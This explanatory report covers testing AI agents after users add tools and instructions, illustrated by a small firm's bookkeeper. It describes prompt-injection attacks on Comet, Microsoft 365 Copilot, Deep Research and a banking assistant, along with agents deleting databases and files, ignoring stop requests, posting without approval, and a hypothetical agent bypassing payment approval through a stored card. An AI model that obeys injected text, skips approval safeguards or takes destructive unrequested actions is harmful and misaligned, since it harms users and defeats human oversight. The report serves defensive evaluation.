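Several studies of coding agents support this approach. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, although one model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of the scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), success rates for the same model differed by no more than eight points between scaffolds over 300 trials, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed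 by up to a factor of 40.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides some similar evidence on misbehaviour. It measures how often agents exploit planted shortcuts to get a good score. GPT-5.4's rate was 4.7 points higher in a shared scaffold than in its own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 4.2 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only about 100 matched comparisons for each model, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

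The pattern is weaker in medicine. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), the model explained 58% of the variation in results, the scaffold 12%, and the particular pairing of model and scaffold another 12%. The rest came from differences between repeated runs. No scaffold was best for every model and task.

An agent can also get similar average scores in two scaffolds but fail on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on a benchmark about reproducing published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be due to chance. In one test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered a model's result by up to four tasks out of 15, but repeating another run with exactly the same configuration altered the result by two tasks.

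How many scaffolds should testers sample? Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to see how reliably they ranked models. On a scale from 0 to 1, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks covered few scaffolds. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, reliability approaches

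V_model / (V_model + V_pairing / number of scaffolds),

where V_model is the variation between models, and V_pairing is the variation from models doing better in some scaffolds than in others. If the two are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. The calculation concerns rankings by success rather than rates of harm, but it shows why more tasks in one configuration can't replace tests of other configurations.

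All of this evidence compares scaffolds written by professionals, so it is less useful for the instructions, memory and tool combinations that users choose themselves. *History Anchors* also suggests that similar instructions may not always produce similar behaviour.

### Relying on what the model learned in training

Developers could avoid anticipating each configuration by training a model to behave well in general, but only if the trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar instructions, tools and scaffolds.

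Some agentic abilities do appear to carry over from one scaffold to another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tests that changed the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. The developer reports that the model's agentic abilities transferred well, and links this to the variety of tools and formats in its training. This is the developer's own assessment, and it concerns ability rather than safety.

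*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, across 13 models, the ability to distinguish safe from unsafe requests depended strongly on the model, while system prompts mainly changed how readily it refused. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* similarly found that models with tools still represented much of the information about whether a request was harmful, but used a different threshold for refusing. So training may give a model a fairly stable ability to recognise harmful requests, while its configuration affects how readily it refuses them.

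Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that current safety training is enough for agents. They argue that it mostly compares short text answers, whereas an agent receives messy information, takes many kinds of action and responds to the results over a long period. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. Training models inside scaffolds should help, but customers can put a model into a scaffold its developer has never seen.

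There is no simple fix inside the model either. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool use in four of five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, mostly by stopping the call rather than making it safe.

### Limiting what users can add

Deployers can also make the problem smaller. If the assistant with 20 optional tools allowed no more than three at once, the number of possible sets would fall from 1,048,576 to 1,351. A deployer could realistically test each set several times. It could also forbid particular combinations or require approval for some actions regardless of the user's settings.

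This works only if the permitted tools are narrow. A limit of three tools does little if one of them is a browser, and general-purpose tools already made up half of the downloads that Stein counted. The limits must also be hard to remove. If customers access a model through an API and write their own scaffold, the company serving the model may have no control over which tools they connect. Limits also make agents less useful. Without a browser, the bookkeeper would have to collect some of her invoices by hand.

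None of the experiments above tested a limit on the number or combination of tools, and the closest evidence is about instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that an explicit safety reminder in the prompt reduced unsafe actions for most models, though the size of the reduction varied by model and risk. It concludes that such reminders can't replace permission controls or monitoring.

### What pre-deployment evaluation can still establish

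Tests before release are good at finding failures that don't depend on an unusual configuration. In *History Anchors*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harmful actions in 76% of scenarios with the neutral prompt, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48%. A developer could find and address a problem like that without knowing its customers' instructions. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, though failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

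Tests can also compare complete systems. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A company that ships an agent with a fixed scaffold and default settings can therefore learn a lot by testing the whole agent. Gringras warns against reducing the results to one safety score for a release decision, because the estimated reliability of such a score in that study was 0.251 (confidence interval 0 to 0.879).

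Before release, the developer could test the default assistant thoroughly, and could test mail and payments together because many customers are likely to combine them. The developer could then give an upper bound on failures for those configurations. The bookkeeper's agent also has a borrowed month-end package and logins to a dozen supplier sites, so someone would have to show that it behaves like the tested configurations or test it after she has set it up.

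## How can a new instruction or tool create a new risk?

A new instruction or tool can create a risk by giving the agent more actions, interacting badly with something already connected, or exposing the agent to text the user has never read. It can also lead the agent to apply an old instruction to cases the user didn't have in mind, or make an ordinary mistake much more harmful. The harm may begin with an attacker, a user's error or a model's error, and several known incidents required more than one of these causes.

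### More tools, more possible actions

Any tool that can change something expands what an agent can do, and general-purpose action tools expand it the most. Stein contrasts a tool that sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase with Desktop Commander, which lets an agent operate a computer by mouse clicks. The model determines how likely an agent is to go wrong, but what the agent can do when that happens depends on its tools. An agent with only reasoning tools might deceive its user, but it can't delete a file or send money itself.

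The bookkeeper's payments tool only lets the agent make payments from the firm's account, but her browser lets it do nearly anything she could do on the supplier sites, such as ordering stock, changing a delivery address or cancelling a contract. She set the payments tool to ask for her approval, but an approval rule on one tool doesn't cover the same action taken through another. If a supplier's site has the firm's card on file, the agent could pay there through the browser without asking her.

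A browser also exposes the agent to text written by strangers. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter malicious instructions on the open web, but can carry them out only if it has the tools to do so. A browser that can submit forms therefore makes an attack both more likely and potentially more damaging.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction it should follow. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. An agent has a similar weakness because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one sequence of text, and models can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Willison distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which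 someone, usually the user, directly tricks a model into breaking its own rules. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the agent's user.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had this weakness in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that had instructions hidden in a comment. Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. An attacker could have used them to take over the Perplexity account. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that protection didn't help because Comet was acting with the user's logins.

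The demonstration harmed nobody. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was building a competing agent, but they published the steps and a timeline. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. Brave published the flaw on 20 August and later found that it still wasn't fully fixed. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another way to inject instructions into Comet, through screenshots. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the original attack. Srikumar and Nguyen write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that the injection sent Comet to a banking site for the user's credentials, but Chaikin and Sahib mention banking only as a possible target.

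There is also evidence that people have tried this outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text shows that someone attempted the attack, but not whether any agent paid.

### Tools that become dangerous together

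Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. For example, an instruction hidden in a stranger's email can't get private files out if the agent has no way to send anything, and an attacker can't instruct an agent that sees only text its user wrote, even if it can read files and send mail. Ways to send information out are hard to eliminate, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image from a web address that contains it.

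One tool can provide the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The bookkeeper's mailbox contains private data as well as untrusted text, since anyone can email her, and her agent can send mail. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public bug reports and private code, and propose changes where outsiders could see them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail, documents and chats, also had all three. The security start-up Aim Security found a security flaw in it in January 2025, after studying it for about three months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions, which Copilot would read while scanning the user's mail. Copilot would then gather sensitive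 data from internal files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Copilot would put this data into a web request that the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) reports that the attack also evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said no customers were affected. Fixing the flaw took five months, partly because a first attempt in April left further problems.

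Microsoft controlled all of Copilot, so it could change whichever part it needed to. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. When users combine tools themselves, a deployer can still refuse some combinations or restrict what its scaffold sends, so Willison's argument that vendors can do nothing for these users is a little too strong. But if the bookkeeper connects one company's mailbox to another company's browser, neither company may know about the combination.

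Willison is also suspicious of filters said to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can send more than one email. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't fully independent. A filter that catches one message will probably catch a near copy, but an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording.

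A victim may see little sign that an agent has sent their data to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a test of ChatGPT's Deep Research, connected to Gmail and the web. Invisible text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request to that address might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software.

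The trifecta doesn't cover every harmful combination. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested an assistant inside a banking app. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account with an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could present a convincing, personalised phishing message. The attack didn't require the assistant to send data to the attacker, because the phishing message reached the customer in the assistant's own answer. Their company, which sells security for agents, ran the test to help the bank, so the result shows a weakness but doesn't document a theft.

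### Text and code from tool providers

Suppose the payment provider adds an instruction to its tool description for agents to include the latest invoice with each payment. The change might be helpful, but the bookkeeper's agent would start sending invoices to the provider without her agreeing to it or even seeing the instruction.

A malicious provider could put a prompt injection in the same place. More simply, it could change what the tool does, because the tool runs on the provider's own server. An update to a mail server could keep every tool name and description the same while secretly copying each message to someone else. The agent would make the same calls and receive the same results as before, so its trajectory would look normal.

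Attackers can also take over a trustworthy provider's releases. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes an attack from early 2026 in which someone put an instruction in the title of a public bug report for Cline, a coding tool. An AI bot that sorted the reports followed the instruction. The attack led to the theft of credentials for publishing on npm, a public software registry, and then to the release of a malicious package. Carefully checking Cline before installing it would not have protected a user from the new release.

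Instructions can also arrive in a file that nobody meant to install. Coding agents look for project instructions in files named AGENTS.md. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that in autumn 2026 the company Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. It was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to an account without its password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The company couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website placed it through the browser. Its researchers reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code, and they see no bug for the developers to fix because the agents are supposed to follow such files.

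The bookkeeper's borrowed month-end package could carry unwanted instructions too, even if her colleague meant well. If the agent has memory, an injection can also outlast the document that contained it. For example, if an email leads the agent to save a false note about a supplier's bank account, the agent may use that note weeks after she has deleted the email. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory among the methods that four research teams used to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

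### Old instructions in new situations

People write standing instructions with particular cases in mind, but the agent applies them to any case that seems to fit. Before the bookkeeper connected her assistant to any tools, she might have written, "Always use the most recent bank details a supplier has given us." The instruction then affected only drafts, which she read before sending. After she connects the payments tool, the same instruction determines which account receives the money. A fraudster could then redirect a payment by emailing that a supplier has changed banks, without hiding any instructions in the email. The attack would exploit the user's error, and the model might have done nothing wrong, since the agent would be following her own rule.

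When she adds a tool, nothing prompts her to reread the instruction she wrote months earlier. If the agent runs on a schedule, it also keeps following that instruction on mornings when she is busy with something else.

Clear instructions can fail in a new setting too. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the head of safety at Meta's AI division, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that the agent had worked properly on a test account but began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages in her main mailbox. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that she had clearly instructed it not to delete mail, and that it carried on when she told it to stop. This looks like an error by the model or its scaffold, but the move to a different mailbox triggered it,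 so the test account was not a good substitute for the real one.

### Permissions and the size of a loss

Broad permissions can make an agent's mistakes more expensive, even if they don't make them more frequent. If the bookkeeper's agent misreads a €1,250.00 invoice as €125,000, a €2,000 limit per payment prevents the loss. Without a limit, the firm depends on her noticing the error when she approves the payment.

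An agent can also have permissions that its user doesn't know about. In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted his company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds. According to bubbles.town, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume.

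When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that parts of the story rest on the chatbot's account, which may be unreliable, and notes that the company eventually recovered its data. There was no attacker. The agent took a destructive step that its task didn't call for, PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and Railway's design let one mistaken call reach the backups too.

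A case from September 2026 shows why telling an agent to leave files alone is a poor substitute for denying it permission to change them. A developer told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and not touch the originals. Ten of its eleven jobs went well, but the last required rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to other locations on the computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which protected some junctions but missed folders nested below them. The script followed junctions into the live project and deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that could have restored them.

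TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer found out because the agent told him what it had done. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm. The developer said that the faulty script was the agent's error and the lack of a proper backup was his own. He had put the correct rule in the prompt, but that only influences what the model writes. Once the script was running, it could delete anything his user account could. Read-only access to the originals would have prevented the loss even with the same faulty script.

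Similar reports have continued with newer models, which shows that the problem has persisted across several generations. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and backups restored only part of the data. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described an agent that reportedly erased months of editing after someone gave it access to the production server. These reports can't show how common such losses are, because the news doesn't cover agents that leave data intact.

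### When a person acts on the agent's answer

An agent with few permissions can still cause harm through someone who has more. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, says the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

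The exposure triggered a major security alert, which Meta classed at its second-highest level of severity. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Srikumar and Nguyen summarise the incident as an agent exposing the data, which leaves out the second employee. The agent's own unauthorised action was to publish a forum post, labelled as written by AI. The data became accessible only after the second employee, who had greater permissions, acted on the post's advice.

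Stein's distinction between reasoning and action tools is less clear in practice. Even an assistant that isn't connected to other systems can lead to a bad payment if its user trusts a wrong answer, although the user at least has a chance to check it first.

### The bookkeeper's four configurations

The same mechanisms apply as the bookkeeper adds instructions and tools to her agent. The table lists the harmful sequences that each addition makes possible and those that her settings still rule out.

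| Configuration | Harmful sequences that become possible | What cannot happen yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconnected assistant | It gives wrong advice or a faulty draft, and she uses it; text she pastes in from a supplier distorts the answer | The assistant reads her mailbox, sends a message or changes a file by itself |
| Mail and files | A hidden instruction in an email leads it to send private files to a stranger; a mistake overwrites shared records; a false note in memory affects later runs | The agent makes a payment itself, though it can email a colleague a false request for one |
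| Payments | A forged change of bank details leads it to propose a payment to a fraudster, and she approves it; it misreads an amount, and she misses the error | A payment without her approval; orders or account changes on supplier sites |
| Browser | A web page steers it into ordering goods or changing an account; it pays with a stored card, avoiding the approval step; it enters private data in an online form | Use of accounts it has no way to log in to |

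Her exposure to data theft increases most when she connects the mailbox and files, before the agent can spend any money. That step gives the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages all at once. This may not feel dangerous, because reading invoices and answering suppliers is routine office work.

Her approval of each payment is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on the information she sees. If the request shows a familiar supplier's name and a new account number, she has to notice that the number has changed. To catch the forged email, she would also have to check the change with the supplier through another channel.

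The browser weakens even the limit in the last row. Many websites send password resets and login codes by email, and her agent can read her email. As in the Comet demonstration, the agent could use the mailbox to get into an account whose password she never gave it. She connected the mailbox so the agent could file invoices and the browser so it could download them, but together they may give it access to most of the online accounts she registered with that address.

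## How can an agent be evaluated after its user has configured it?

The bookkeeper's combination of instructions, tools and permissions exists only after she has put it together, and she keeps changing it, so someone has to keep evaluating the agent for as long as it is in use. They record the configuration, rerun a short set of tests whenever it changes, try new tools where mistakes do no harm, widen the agent's work gradually, grade a sample of its real tasks, and turn each failure into a new test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contains a checklist for organisations that covers most of these steps. The checklist draws on research into software testing and debugging, but the paper presents no experiment showing that organisations that follow it have fewer failures.

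### Testing again after each change

A useful record of the configuration includes the model version, the system prompt, the user's instructions and packages, the tools with their descriptions, the permissions, and a copy of the agent's memory. Software can reduce each item to a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the item changes, and compare it with the earlier fingerprint before every run. If the payment provider adds a sentence to a tool description, the fingerprints no longer match and the tests start.

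A fingerprint stays the same when a provider changes what a tool does but not its description, so the tests also need to run at regular intervals. Regular tests suit memory too, better than tests triggered by each change, because memory changes after nearly every run.

The bookkeeper's test set might contain 30 old tasks whose right results she knows. Most would be ordinary invoices, but a few should be awkward, such as a duplicate invoice, an email announcing new bank details, and a message with a hidden instruction. Agents can word a good answer in many ways and take different steps to the same result, so an exact comparison with last month's output would produce many false failures. Huo and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that check properties instead. The bookkeeper could check that the amount paid equals the amount on the invoice, and that changing the order of the morning's emails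 doesn't change which invoices the agent pays.

The same test can also pass on one run and fail on the next. If a change makes the agent mishandle duplicate invoices 20% of the time, 20 runs have a 99% chance of showing at least one failure. If the error rate is only 1%, that chance falls to 18%. A short test set can therefore show that a change has broken something, but it will miss most rare errors. According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's test set is large enough.

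Model updates need the same treatment as new tools. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that a newer model could break an agent whose prompts and software relied on the old model's behavior, so a team might keep both models running.

### Trying a new tool where mistakes do no harm

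Before giving an agent a new tool, a tester can connect the tool to a copy of the data or disable its actions. With a disabled payments tool, the scaffold records the payment the agent tried to make and returns an invented confirmation, so the agent continues as if it had paid. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked in similar ways. One team let its agents investigate faults in live systems and write bug reports, but not change anything. Others had agents make changes in an isolated environment, where automatic rules checked the changes before they reached the real system.

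A good copy has no working links or credentials that lead to the real data, unlike the test copy through which Claude Code's script reached live files. It should also be about as large and untidy as the original, since OpenClaw worked properly on a test mailbox but not on the real one. The bookkeeper would probably have to copy real mail, which would put her suppliers' private information in a second place.

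After the trial, the tester should read the agent's answer and also inspect the copy to see which files the agent wrote, which records it changed and which services it called. A trial can still miss problems that would occur with the real service. A fake payment service won't decline a card or time out unless someone programs it to, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the service is fake.

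### Widening use in stages

After the trial, the agent can start on a small amount of real work. The bookkeeper might let it prepare payments for two weeks while she submits them herself. She could then let it submit payments under €200 to ten familiar suppliers, with her approval, and later extend this to all suppliers. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next one and a way to return to the previous one. Payments should come late because a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, whereas edited files are easy to restore from a backup.

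Staged use produces evidence slowly. By the earlier calculation for tests with no failures, she would need about 300 error-free payments to put a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the error rate. At 20 invoices a week, that takes 15 weeks. If she connects another tool in week ten, the earlier payments are evidence about a configuration she no longer uses.

Many organisations limit their agents in this way. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 52% mainly served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby. These answers date from April to November 2025, and the limits may have loosened since.

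### Grading the trajectory as well as the answer

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reports, "Paid €1,250 to the paper supplier for invoice 4417." The amount, supplier and invoice are correct, and the supplier confirms that the money arrived. Someone who graded only the report, or only the report and the payment, would pass the agent.

The trajectory shows that the agent first called the payments tool, which held the payment for the user's approval. She was in a meeting, so the agent logged in to the supplier's website and paid with the stored card. The result was right, but the agent had bypassed the only safeguard she had set, and it could also pay a forged invoice this way.

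Grading trajectories also reveals correct results reached by luck, as when an agent takes bank details from an unverified email that happens to be genuine. The grader should look for broken rules instead of comparing each trajectory with one reference solution, because many sequences of steps can be acceptable. For example, a person or a program can check the rule "Never pay through a route that skips approval."

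Huo and colleagues note that the trajectory of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, and that a mistake at step 7 may have no visible effect until step 50. Even leading models have been poor at identifying the step that caused a failure. Recognising that an agent broke a rule is often easier than finding out why. Neither kind of grading will detect a mail server that secretly copies messages.

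People can read only a sample of an agent's real trajectories. In at least two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a language model graded each output and gave its confidence. Experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can reveal cases where the model was confident but wrong. It is also necessary for estimating how often the agent fails, since reviewing only the low-confidence cases would make failures look too common.

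When a reviewer finds a failure, the last step is to recreate the situation as a test. For the stored-card payment, the test would hold a payment while the browser has access to a saved card, and the agent would pass if it waited for approval. Users' complaints can supply more cases, but complaints alone give a poor estimate of the failure rate because satisfied or busy users often ignore requests for feedback.

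### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A language model can grade far more trajectories than people can, but it makes mistakes of two kinds. Its catch rate is the share of bad trajectories that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags by mistake. The overall flag rate combines the two:

flag rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

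Solving for the true rate of bad trajectories gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation in different notation. It credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

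Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad trajectories, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and flags 3% of trajectories overall. The estimated true rate of bad trajectories is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 trajectories, the grader would flag 300. About 103 of those would be bad and 197 harmless, so roughly two in three flags would be false alarms. The grader would also miss about 26 bad trajectories.

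The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Estimated true rate, with 3% flagged and an 80% catch rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 0% |

If the false-alarm rate is above 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that the assumed error rates don't fit these trajectories or that the sample was unlucky. The catch rate matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

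People have to measure both error rates by labelling trajectories themselves and comparing their labels with the grader's. If the grader wrongly flags 4 of 200 harmless trajectories, its measured false-alarm rate is 2%, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 harmless trajectories, or 100 hours of reading at two minutes each.

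Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. In the terms used here, it is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − t)² × A(1 − A)/h + t² × C(1 − C)/b] / (C − A)²,

where F is the flag rate, t the true rate, A the false-alarm rate and C the catch rate. The grader has judged n trajectories, and people have labelled h harmless and b bad ones. In the example, with equal numbers of labelled harmless and bad cases, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds roughly 700 times as much variance as uncertainty about the catch rate. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on harmless cases. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small number of each kind and then using the results to divide the remaining work.

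Reviewers still need some failures to measure what share of failures the grader catches. If 1.3% of trajectories contain a failure, they would have to read about 7,800 random trajectories to find 100 failures. They could plant failures instead, but those might be easier for the grader to spot than real ones.

The grader's error rates may also change with the configuration. Suppose the bookkeeper adds a browser and the flag rate rises from 3% to 4%. If the grader's error rates stayed the same, the agent's true failure rate has doubled to about 2.6%. But if the longer browser trajectories raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the true failure rate is still 1.3%.

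Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing a grader's error rates across models can distort comparisons between them. The study used exam questions and measured each grader by the gap between its catch rate and false-alarm rate, which is the denominator of the correction formula. On biology questions, one grader had a gap of 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In a simulation where the grader's quality differed greatly between the models, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

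Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing a grader's error rates, because their correction remains valid if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail. Evaluators can instead label a random sample of the new configuration's trajectories, estimate the failure rate from those labels, and use the automated grades to make the estimate more precise. This method was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it requires new labels for each configuration.

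The correction has little value for one user. A run each weekday gives the bookkeeper about 250 trajectories a year, and the grader would flag only seven or eight, so she can read those herself. A deployer with thousands of similar customers could use the correction to estimate a failure rate, provided it checks that the grader works equally well across their configurations.

### What organisations test

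Most of the evidence on practice comes from organisations that build agents, and it suggests that they rely heavily on human judgement. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation methods used human reviewers, 52% used language models as graders and 42% used fixed rules. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on expert or user feedback, monitoring the agent in use, or comparing two versions with real users.

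One team said that each client's tools and local wording made a standard set of tests infeasible, and others spent months collecting and labelling cases. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance might become apparent only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. Programmers can check an agent's work more easily because they can run the code.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies. In 70.4% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 25.9% had no explicit criteria for judging their agents. About 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. The sample is small, but that last figure suggests that many companies would struggle to tell whether a change made their agent better or worse, which is the first step of this routine.

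Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined the public code of 157 popular agent projects:

| What the project contained | Share of 157 projects |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Tests related to security or safety | 60.5% |
| Benchmarks, task evaluations or attack exercises | 49.7% |
| Tests for prompt injection or similar attacks | 5.1% |

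These figures measure only whether a project had any such test, not how good the test was. The companies behind some projects may also test privately. Even so, only eight projects had visible tests for the kind of attack that worked against Comet and Copilot.

Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the projects gave the agent several routes to similar powers, so a safeguard on one route might not cover another. Of those, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation but didn't always apply it consistently. The bookkeeper's stored card is an example of the same problem. A useful test for almost any configuration is to block an action on its normal route and see whether the agent completes it another way.

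### The gaps NIST found

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe why such work is difficult. The document, numbered NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers and published its findings in March 2026. It divides monitoring after deployment into six categories, which would apply to the bookkeeper's agent roughly as follows:

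| Category | What it measures | Example for the bookkeeper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the agent still match invoices to the right suppliers? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Did the 7 a.m. run start and finish? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Does she read the approval requests? |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Does the agent follow hidden instructions in email? |
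| Compliance | Adherence to laws and rules | Does it keep financial records for long enough? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do many firms' agents make the same error? |

The workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and often didn't know what to measure. They also lacked reliable sets of correct answers, which an organisation needs to establish a baseline or measure its grader's errors. Rao and colleagues found too little sharing of information about incidents and too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other. They also found that systems that behave deceptively when someone is watching are hard to detect. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff were obstacles in every category.

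Participants also disagreed, or had no answer, about how often to monitor and what should trigger a new evaluation. Retesting an agent after each configuration change is sensible, but it isn't an established standard. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published claims but didn't measure how common each problem was. Their literature review ended in June 2025, before much of the growth in agents that users configure themselves.

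### Who could test for an individual user?

The bookkeeper has no test team. She knows which payments are correct, but she can't see the system prompt and may not know when the model changes. She probably also can't build a realistic copy of a supplier's website. NIST's *New Report*, the web page announcing the document, lists how to reduce the monitoring burden on users as an open question.

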